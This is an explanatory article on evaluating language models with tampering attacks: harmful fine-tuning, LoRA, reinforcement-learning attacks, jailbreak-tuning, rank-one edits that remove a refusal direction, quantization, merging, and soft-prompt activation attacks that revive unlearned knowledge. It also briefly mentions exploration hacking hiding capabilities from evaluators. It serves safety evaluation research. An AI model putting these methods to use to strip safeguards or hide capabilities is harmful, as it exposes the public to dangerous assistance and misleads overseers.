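# Generalized adversarial attacks as an evaluation technique: fine-tuning a language model, changing its internal states and reading its representations

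## What a generalized attack is and why evaluators use it

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an attempt to make the model fail. When the model is a large language model, the attack is usually a prompt, and the failure is usually an answer that the developer trained the model not to give. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers run such attacks to find out what a model could do if someone misused it. In a generalized adversarial attack, the tester can also train the model further, alter its internal state (activations) while it runs, or read information from that state without changing it. The MIT researcher Stephen Casper (2024), in *Can Generalized Adversarial Testing Enable More Rigorous LLM Safety Evals?*, proposed attacks on weights and activations to evaluate models more rigorously, including models that the public can reach only through prompts.

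### The parts of a model that an attacker can touch

A language model processes tokens, short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta that appears in many of the experiments, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The model converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes the vectors through 32 layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's current vector and those of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

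The vectors at each layer are the model's activations, also called hidden states or representations. The model computes them anew for each prompt. The weights, eight billion numbers in this example, determine how each layer turns one set of vectors into the next, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model again. An attacker can therefore change the input tokens, the weights, or the activations at any layer.

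According to research summarized in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026), the first layers of a multilingual model handle the input's surface form, the middle layers handle concepts that do not depend on the language, and the last layers prepare words in a particular language. Someone who changes the activations in the middle layers can therefore act on something close to a concept, which a prompt can reach only through its wording.

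### Why training may suppress a capability without removing it

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on a chosen set of examples or rewards. In the ordinary form of fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt x with a desired response y, and training adjusts the weights W to lower the quantity

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; W)

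where yₜ is the response's token at position t. Each token of the desired response becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Refusal training fine-tunes a model with examples or rewards that favour declining harmful requests, but the model may still be able to fulfil them. Unlearning goes further and tries to remove particular knowledge or skills from the model. The developer chooses a forget set and a retain set and minimizes a sum of the form J(forget) + λ · J(retain). The forget term might favour "I don't know" over the true answer, the retain term protects everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines successful unlearning as producing a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forget set.

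Most versions of both procedures score only the model's output (some unlearning methods also act on activations). Training can then reach a good score by stopping the model from using the knowledge in its answers, which may take a much smaller change than erasing the knowledge. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small artificial models. They knew each model's capabilities in advance because they had compiled them into the weights or trained them in on artificial grammars. One model could count how often a certain letter occurred in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count a different letter, on data where adding a constant q to the old count always gave the right answer.

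Across such tasks, fine-tuning mostly left the old capability in place and added a small transformation on top, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". Their evidence was that deleting a few weights or neurons could restore the capability, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could still recover the old answer, and a few training steps on relevant data revived the behaviour. Toy models that count letters are much simpler than a commercial chatbot, but the researchers also found supporting evidence in models trained on simple children's stories.

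Refusal training had a similar effect on real models of that period. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B, before any safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the share fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than an opening phrase. Qi and colleagues also compared safety-trained models with their counterparts without safety training, and found most of the difference in the first few tokens of the response. When they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

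Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and safety training can reach further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged method that suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training at positions 20 to 100 of the response. The general problem remains, however. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusal in three models of eight or nine billion weights. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, that did not reduce general ability, and that developers could correct with small edits. None of the methods met all three goals.

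Xiang and colleagues have more direct evidence on unlearning. They taught two models facts about invented authors, which the models could not have met in pretraining, and then trained the models to forget some of them. Adding one fixed vector to the activations brought back 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B. A vector that is the same for every question can hardly supply the separate answers, so these must have remained in the weights. The half that did not return in Qwen may be gone or only harder to reach.

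### From a search over prompts to a wider search

Write f(x; W) for the response of a model with weights W to a prompt x, and s for a score of how harmful a response is. An input-space attack is a search for the prompt with the highest score:

maximize s(f(x; W)) over x

People do this without changing the model's weights, either by hand, with a second language model that keeps rewriting the prompt, or with algorithms that swap tokens one at a time.

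A tampering attack adds two more things to search over, a change ΔW to the weights and a change δ to the activations h at some layer:

maximize s(f(x; W + ΔW, h + δ)) over x, ΔW and δ, with ΔW and δ inside a budget

The attack is a weight-space attack, usually fine-tuning, when δ is zero. When ΔW is zero, it is a latent-space attack, which lasts only as long as the attacker keeps intervening in the running model. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses latent-space attacks to train more robust models and expresses the budget as a limit on the length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. It also keeps every activation within the range that occurs in ordinary use, to lower the risk of pushing the model into a state that has no bearing on its real behaviour.

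Without such a limit, the attack would be uninformative, because enough fine-tuning can teach a model things it never knew. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that earlier researchers studying image classifiers would not have accepted fine-tuning as an attack, because an attacker could simply train the classifier to be wrong. People who attack language models, however, want harmful information, and they do not mind if the model gets worse at everything else.

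In an extraction attack, the adversary trains a reader r and examines r(h) without changing W or h, for example to see whether the activations hold a fact that the model's answers do not reveal. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user has come across as conservative or liberal, that is better evidence than any number of sample conversations that the model's answers do not depend on the user's apparent politics.

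The score s is a weak spot in all of this. Nobody has a formal definition of harm, and researchers often let another language model act as judge. According to Rando and colleagues, many such judges count every response that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when its content is harmless. Much of the published work therefore relies on a few standard benchmarks:

- WMDP-Bio consists of multiple-choice questions about biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses, and its main role is to test unlearning; pure guessing gives 25%.
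- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, which evaluators use to check a model's utility, its performance on ordinary tasks.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options per question.
- StrongREJECT pairs a set of forbidden requests with an automated grader that scores how far a response complies and how useful it would be.

### Who can do what

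Casper, Ezell and colleagues borrow their scale of access from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as next-token probabilities. White-box access gives the auditor the weights and activations and allows fine-tuning. They add de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. The table applies the scale to the people who might attack or test a model in practice.

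| | Search for prompts | Change the weights | Change activations | Read activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of an API (a paid connection to a model on the developer's servers) | Yes | No | No | No; at most some output probabilities |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Yes | Yes, by way of the provider's training system | No | No |
| Holder of open or stolen weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
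| Evaluator with full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The evaluator in the last row may also get what Casper, Ezell and colleagues call outside-the-box information, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Someone with stolen weights would normally lack it. But anyone who holds the weights faces none of the filters that a company puts around its model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who runs the model can easily switch these filters off.

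OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would restrict the creation of self-serve fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027. According to a company email that a customer quotes in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can keep training until then, and models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base model.

### What prompt testing cannot establish

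For most models most of the time, evaluators search over prompts only. Let T be the set of prompts they try. The highest score they find obeys a simple inequality:

max of s(f(x; W)) over x in T ≤ max of s(f(x; W)) over all x

The test result is a lower bound on the worst the model can do under any prompt. Evaluators cannot tell from the test alone how far the result lies below that worst case.

The gap is certain to close only if T covers every possible input, which is impossible. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Llama-3-8B's vocabulary allows 128,000²⁰, or about 10¹⁰², such strings, while the universe is usually estimated to contain about 10⁸⁰ particles. A machine testing a billion prompts per second since the Big Bang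 would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶. Twenty tokens is only about a sentence, and real conversations can run to many thousands of tokens.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, and prompt testing finds as much as it does because testers look where trouble is likely. But some gibberish gets past a model's refusals, and some of the best-known attack algorithms use the model's gradients to construct it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues consider it highly improbable that human intuition or a black-box search would find such strings.

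OpenAI had reported that its o1-preview and o1-mini models could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. In an October 2024 talk, *Powering Up Capability Evaluations*, Casper (2024) did not dispute this claim but read it as a minimum for what the models could do. On this view, evaluations that consist only of inputs and outputs have a built-in bias toward underestimating the worst case.

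### The case for open weights and the case for closed models

Casper's argument for generalized testing has two parts, and the stronger one concerns models whose weights are open or might leak. People outside the company can fine-tune these models and alter their activations, so an evaluator who does the same is measuring a real threat. Developers have not always run such tests. Meta's published safety work on Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly included no tampering attacks, although anyone could download the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues found the same omission in the technical reports of most leading open-weight models. The only exception they knew of was OpenAI's gpt-oss, though their survey mainly reflects releases from 2025. The remaining question is whether the evaluator puts in as much effort as a determined attacker would.

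The other part concerns closed models, which outsiders can only prompt. Casper draws on safety engineering to explain why evaluators should test these models under attacks that no user can carry out. In an earlier talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) gave the example of a building with a factor of safety of five, which engineers design to bear five times the greatest load they expect. Evaluators would likewise put a model under more stress than any user could, by making small changes to its activations and weights. If the model holds up, one can be more confident that it will also hold up against prompts nobody has thought of. Casper hypothesizes that when a model fails, the attack has exploited "existing neural circuitry", which some rare prompt or anomaly might also set off. The wrapper experiments make this plausible, at least when the change is small.

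The result of a generalized attack does not guarantee an upper limit on the danger from prompts. Let P be the worst score that any prompt can produce, and Q the worst score that prompts and tampering together can produce. Q is at least as large as P, because a tamperer is free to change nothing. An evaluator who knew Q would therefore have an upper limit on P. But evaluators do not know Q. They search for it, and the worst score they find is only a lower bound on Q, which may be below P. A search that uses tampering is more likely to come close to its own worst case than a search over prompts, because activations and weights are continuous quantities that an algorithm can improve step by step, whereas tokens are discrete.

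The engineering analogy is also weak because a building's overload is the same kind of force as its normal load, so a factor of five has a clear meaning, but nobody can say how many steps of fine-tuning amount to five times a hostile prompt. An altered model may also fail by a different mechanism than an unaltered model given a hostile prompt, which Che and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. Casper, Schulze and colleagues note that some activation states cannot arise from any real input, so a latent-space attack may uncover a failure that no user could cause. Tampering can also miss a failure that users could cause, for example if the model can be persuaded over many turns and the tampering doesn't affect whatever makes it susceptible to that.

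Prompt testing does not have this difficulty, because a user could get any harmful answer that it finds. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses that the results of prompt testing are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. When a closed model fails only under tampering, the evaluator has a reason to look harder for a prompt with the same effect. Che and colleagues went on to test how often such a prompt exists by comparing tampering and prompt attacks on 65 versions of one model.

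## Attacks that change a model's weights

Most published tampering attacks are fine-tuning attacks. Developers fine-tune models often, so the tools are free and mature, and anyone who has a model's weights can use them. Other weight-space attacks need little or no training, and an evaluator can learn things from them that fine-tuning can't show.

### A fine-tuning attack step by step

The evaluator first runs a safety or capability test on the unmodified model. They then choose a training set D of prompts x with desired responses y, and make sure that none of it appears in the test. The model's loss on this set is an average of the quantity that ordinary fine-tuning lowers:

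L(W) = −(1/|D|) Σ log p(y | x; W), summed over the pairs (x, y) in D

The attack searches for a change to the weights that makes this loss small:

minimize L(W + ΔW) over ΔW, using at most N examples and T steps

At each step, the training software computes the gradient ∇L, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. It then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction, with η setting the size of the step:

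ΔW ← ΔW − η∇L(W + ΔW)

When the training budget runs out, the evaluator reruns the original test under the original conditions. The finding is the change in the test score, because a low training loss shows only that the model can reproduce its training answers.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran an early version of this test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. They then gave it 330 other harmful instructions, and GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst grade rose from 1.8% before training to 88.8% after ten examples and 91.8% after a hundred. Llama's share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after ten examples and 80.0% after a hundred, and its ten-example training took only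 five gradient steps. Ten examples cannot contain the answers to 330 other instructions, so the training must mostly have removed the refusals and left the model to answer from what it already knew.

Safeguards have become more durable since then, though perhaps less than their designers report. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues observe that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. A defence that survived thousands of steps might still take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to break, so a budget stated in steps can seem larger than it is.

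### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that leaves the original weights W frozen and builds the change from two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. In a LoRA of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W. The product BA is the same size as W, so LoRA can change every entry of W, but it can't change them all independently. Matrix A reduces the input vector from 4,096 numbers to 16, and matrix B expands those 16 into a correction to the output.

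*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that models attacked with LoRA forget less of their general ability than with full fine-tuning, but also learn less. However, a model needs to learn little to stop refusing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tampering attacks, reports nearly the same average harm from LoRA as from full fine-tuning.

In a preliminary test that also used LoRA, larger models scored at least as badly as small ones. On StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, the attacked Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Larger models may score higher because they write better answers once they comply, which raises their StrongREJECT scores. The results give no reason to expect that size protects a model, although the largest open-weight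 models are much larger than those tested.

A successful LoRA attack shows that an attacker with modest hardware could do the same. If the attack fails, the reason may be that LoRA restricts weight changes to a few directions, so the natural next test is full fine-tuning.

### Harmless training data

An attacker doesn't need harmful examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst-grade answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 4.5% to 23.9% and Llama's from 0.6% to 12.1%.

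Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. The formula for L makes both explanations plausible. It contains only the probability of the new answers, all of which comply with their instructions, so it doesn't penalize a change that also makes refusals less likely. If refusal depends mainly on the first few words of a response, as it did in models of that period, making helpful openings slightly more likely could be enough to prevent refusals.

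Newer models have the same problem. A 2026 survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that benign samples alone can still compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models, and Hossain and colleagues saw the same in their benchmark. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the samples. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a method that uses harmless examples to undo refusal. Llama-3.1-8B had a safety score of 88.46% after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.65% after the refusal-undoing method. A test with everyday data therefore estimates how much damage an honest customer might do by accident, and an attacker could do far more with data that looks just as harmless.

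### Benign relearning

Fine-tuning an unlearned model can test whether the forgotten knowledge comes back. Training on the forgotten material would show little, since the model might just learn it again. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, therefore used benign relearning, which trains the model on text that is related to the removed subject but does not contain the answers being tested.

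In the main experiment, the researchers unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from two small models. They wrote the relearning text from public articles of general knowledge and checked that it contained no direct answers to the test questions. The test was 70 questions from the WMDP benchmark without the answer options, and a language model scored the written answers from 1 to 10. After unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, the average score was 1.27. After relearning it was 6.2, close to the score before unlearning. Unlearning done with LoRA was also easy to reverse. Three methods had cut one model's score from 5.92 to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning brought it back above 5 each time.

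A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how relearning can restore text that the relearning data doesn't contain. They trained a model to memorize lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. When they trained it again on lists cut off right after "Anthony", it became more likely to continue with "Mark", although that name never appeared in the relearning text. After the longest relearning run, the pair returned in every test if the original data had repeated it seven times, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Unlearning may have made each name improbable without removing the link between them, so that restoring the first name restored the second.

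Papers disagree about how close the relearning text must be to the removed subject. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that relearning works better the more the text overlaps with the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes much of this effect to the way BLUR measured it. BLUR's sets of closely related, loosely related and unrelated text differed in size, so a single pass through the larger sets gave the model more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a measurement at one fixed point could miss the peak. When the number of steps was equal and the best score at any point was used, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On a benchmark about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as passages about the characters.

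The same paper proposes that sentence form matters more than subject in relearning. Its test used invented authors whose full names a model had learned and then unlearned. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and the other contained questions about the full names of different authors. The second set was closer in wording to the test questions (a similarity of 0.45, against 0.23, based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another). After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered nothing, while training on the second brought names back after a few updates. This fits the "Anthony Mark" result. Training on "The author's full name is ..." restores the opening of the answer, and the link from that opening to the right name may have survived.

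These examples may make the attack look more effective than it is, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the models on the names and some of the Harry Potter text. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which training on a relearning text revives suppressed knowledge when it moves the model's predictions in the same direction as training on that knowledge would. But the theory covers only knowledge from fine-tuning, and dangerous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining. The evidence that relearning revives pretrained knowledge is mixed. Hu and colleagues succeeded with related articles, but *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that training on general Wikipedia text left unlearned models well below their original accuracy on biology and cybersecurity.

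The result also depends on the form of the test. RMU, a popular unlearning method, scrambles the activations at a chosen layer whenever the forgotten subject comes up. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but could not get it to complete sentences on the subject. An evaluator who used only one of these tests would wrongly predict the result of the other.

### Rewards instead of demonstrations

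Demonstrations show the model what to write. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and an automated scorer rates them. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model produces a group of K answers, the scorer gives them rewards r₁ to r_K, and each answer receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

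Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative advantage. The attacker needs harmful requests and a way to score the model's answers, but doesn't need examples of harmful answers.

Feng and colleagues compared the two approaches on three small models, with the same harmful requests and about the same amount of computing. They tried demonstrations at three step sizes. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

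| | Unsafe answers to StrongREJECT requests | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Hazardous questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| Demonstrations, small steps | 30.0% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| Demonstrations, medium steps | 65.5% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrations, large steps | 68.1% | 49.4% | 11.8% |
| Rewards | 78.6% | 89.2% | 65.3% |

The last column shows scores on WMDP questions rephrased to have an openly malicious purpose, so refusals lower the score. Training on demonstrations either left many refusals in place or damaged the model. Training with rewards removed more refusals and barely lowered the mathematics score, probably because the model learned only from text it had written itself, with a penalty for drifting far from its original behaviour. The demonstrations came from an existing dataset, and better ones might have narrowed the gap, so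 the table does not show that rewards always work better. According to Feng and colleagues, OpenAI also chose reinforcement learning when it looked for the worst its gpt-oss models could do.

Reward attacks work on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that training with rewards on a single prompt undid the safety training of 15 models, including gpt-oss-20b and three smaller models that imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) attacked gpt-oss-20b through a commercial training service, raising its harmfulness score on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 0.25 to 79.2.

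The model's reasoning also changed, from planning a refusal to planning an answer. Huang and colleagues found this surprising because their scorer saw only the final answers. A possible explanation is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if the reasoning counts as part of the response, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a well-rewarded answer. Cautious reasoning before an attack is therefore not evidence that the model would stay cautious after one.

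### Jailbreak-tuning

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. In jailbreak-tuning, the attacker fine-tunes the model to be especially susceptible to one jailbreak and then uses that jailbreak when testing it. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Jailbreak-Tuning* and found it at least as effective as every other attack they tried. Adding the jailbreak only at test time, after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, produced only part of the effect. Three of four OpenAI models kept their scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU after the attack, while GPT-4.1 mini scored lower. In TamperBench, a form of jailbreak-tuning was typically the most severe attack.

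The most useful finding for evaluators is that jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also tended to work better in jailbreak-tuning. An evaluator could test many jailbreaks as prompts, which takes little compute, and then fine-tune with only the strongest. The correlation also suggests that prompt attacks and weight attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses. However, Murphy and colleagues caution that they had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that worked well as plain prompts.

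### Weight changes that need little or no training

Fine-tuning always leaves some doubt about whether knowledge was already in the model or came from the attack. Some other changes to the weights add almost no information, so whatever they recover was probably already there.

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. Jain and colleagues used it to revive old capabilities in their small artificial models. Because pruning only removes weights, a capability that appears afterwards cannot have come from new examples. Pruning can also help locate a safeguard, because if removing a small group of weights ends the refusals, the safeguard depended on that group. A failed attempt is less informative, since the evaluator may have removed the wrong weights or damaged the capability along with the safeguard. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* uses pruning as one of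 four attacks on unlearned models, and finds that a method meant to strengthen unlearning neither consistently raised nor lowered how much the attacks recovered.

A low-rank edit changes a weight matrix along one or a few directions, as LoRA does, but computes the change directly instead of learning it over many steps. In many models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations. If r is a vector of length one in that direction, the edit

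W′ = W − W r rᵀ

makes the matrix ignore whatever part of its input lies along r and leaves its response to everything else unchanged. The change has rank one, the lowest possible. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried such edits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on two versions of it with defences against fine-tuning. One defence, TAR, trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The other, SEAM, makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. On one benchmark, the edit raised the rate of harmful answers from 13% to 85% in the undefended model, from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR.

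These figures favor the attacker because they count an attack as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on a given request. With a single version, chosen in advance on separate requests, the success rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. SEAM penalizes harmful fine-tuning, so an attacker who edits the weights without fine-tuning avoids this penalty. A fine-tuning test alone could therefore have made SEAM look much safer than it was. Other models may respond differently, since *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models are much less effective on modern open ones.

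Quantization stores weights at lower precision so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. At 16 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes; at 4 bits it takes up 4. In the simplest version, each weight becomes the nearest multiple of a step size s:

Q(w) = s · round(w / s)

If s is 0.1 and unlearning moved a weight from 0.51 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and the change is lost. Quantization could therefore remove a safeguard made of many small adjustments without anyone meaning to attack it. Testing the quantized model shows whether the safeguards survive a step that ordinary users take for convenience. Rounding also discards information, so a capability that returns after rounding must already have been in the weights.

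Merging combines two models of the same design by averaging their weights:

W = (1 − t)W₁ + tW₂

Here t sets the second model's share of the merge. People who share open-weight models merge them to combine their skills, and the averaging may remove one model's safeguards. A merging test can reveal this risk even when nobody would fine-tune the model on harmful data. Merging gives weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than pruning or quantization does, because a recovered capability may come from the other model.

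Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list pruning, low-rank edits, quantization and merging among the changes known to impair safety. They note that researchers have not yet studied these threats adversarially alongside training methods meant to resist tampering. Kuo and colleagues do part of this work for low-rank edits.

### Where fine-tuning gives the wrong answer

A model trained on demonstrations learns to imitate them, including their mistakes. If an evaluator's examples are vague or wrong, the trained model may give vague or wrong answers to questions it could have answered well, and the test will understate the danger. For example, after Feng and colleagues' large-step attack, more than two-thirds of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, but it answered only 11.8% of the hazardous questions correctly, fewer than the model that still refused. Researchers can measure this error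 with password-locked models, which show a known capability only when a set string appears in the prompt.

Damage to general ability causes a similar error. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to maximize its StrongREJECT score, with no limit on damage, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten options. Such a model complies with almost anything but may no longer know enough to help. It would also do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and an evaluator who did not check its general ability might conclude that the original model never had that knowledge.

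Training with rewards avoids both problems, but the model can learn only from answers that it produces itself. Suppose a model gives a useful answer once in a thousand attempts, the scorer gives 1 for a useful answer and 0 for anything else, and each group has ten answers. The chance that a group contains at least one useful answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. In the other 99% of groups, all rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

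*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) documents the same problem in training for safety. As the answers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models became more alike, the learning signal faded, even where unsafe behaviour persisted. Feng and colleagues prove a related limit:

‖∇J‖ ≤ C√H

Here J is the expected reward, H is the model's average uncertainty about its next token, and C is a constant. A model that is nearly certain to refuse gives the attacker almost no gradient. As a defence, Feng and colleagues therefore trained the model to be as certain as possible when it responds to harmful requests.

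A flat reward curve is therefore ambiguous. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that developers could conclude that the model lacks a capability when it has never tried the behaviour. Partial credit for partly useful answers can help, because answers that would otherwise all score zero then get different scores. An evaluator can also start with a few demonstrations, so that the model sometimes attempts the behaviour, and then switch to rewards.

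## Attacks that change a model's internal states

Latent-space attacks change a model's activations, not its weights, but like fine-tuning, they raise doubt about whether an answer came from the model or the attack. The change to the activations is a long list of numbers, and an algorithm that can choose those numbers freely may encode the answer in them.

### Searching for a perturbation

The evaluator chooses a layer, runs the model on a prompt x up to that layer, and adds a vector δ to the activations h. The remaining layers then compute the response from h + δ. The attack is a search for the most damaging δ within a size limit ε:

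maximize s(f(x, h + δ)) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The harm score s usually comes from a judge that reads a finished answer, which gives an algorithm no gradient to follow. Attackers so choose a target text y, often an agreeable opening sentence, and search for the δ that makes y most probable. Each gradient step works as in fine-tuning, but changes δ instead of the weights. If the step makes δ longer than ε, the software scales it down to length ε. With ε = 2, for example, the perturbation (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6).

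The result of an attack depends on where the evaluator intervenes and on ε, the limit on the perturbation's size. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used such perturbations to train models. They usually got better results from perturbing several layers, each with its own limit, than from perturbing one. Casper, Schulze and colleagues found it hard to interpret the size of a perturbation or to choose it in a principled way. A perturbation of length 2 might be trivial at one layer and overwhelming at another, so failure rates at several values of ε are more informative than a single pass or fail.

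### Attacks on the input embeddings

A token's embedding is the vector that represents it before the first layer. An attacker who has the model's weights can replace embeddings with any vectors, including ones that match no real token and so can't be supplied by a prompt.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, appended a few free vectors, often called soft tokens, to the embedded prompt. They searched for values that made the model begin its answer with an agreeable sentence, and set no size limit because they wanted to see the worst case. If e stands for the added vectors and L for the loss on the target text, their two versions of the attack are:

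- individual: minimize L(x, e; y) over e, separately for each prompt x
- universal: minimize (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, e; yᵢ) over a single e that serves all N prompts

The individual attack got a harmful answer to every request from all five models in the main comparison. Two of these models had been trained with circuit breaking, a defence that had blocked nearly every attack in its designers' own tests. The average search took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, compared with more than 22 minutes for GCG, a well-known attack that uses gradients to swap tokens. Schwinn and colleagues checked the answer 20 times during each search and counted the attack as successful if any check found a harmful answer.

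For the universal attack, the researchers optimized one perturbation on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. It succeeded on 91.6% of the new requests with Llama-2-7B and on 97.5% and 96.25% with the two circuit-breaking models. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B for 50 steps reached 88.8%, which the universal attack matched after nine steps. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, so these figures measure how often the models stopped refusing, not how dangerous their answers were.

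A customer who can only send text cannot carry out this attack, and replacing each vector with the nearest real token destroys its effect. But Schwinn and colleagues used the attack to get Llama-2 to write jailbreaks in ordinary language, which it generally declined to do otherwise. With 200 attempts per request, these jailbreaks worked for 43.6% of the requests. Che and colleagues later measured how closely the success of latent-space attacks correlates with that of prompt attacks.

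### When the perturbation writes the answer

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books correctly, and the unlearned model answered 3.6% correctly. The target texts were again agreeable openings, which did not contain the answers. The unlearned model's score rose to 25.5% with a separate soft token fitted to each question, and to 30.9% with one soft token shared by all the questions.

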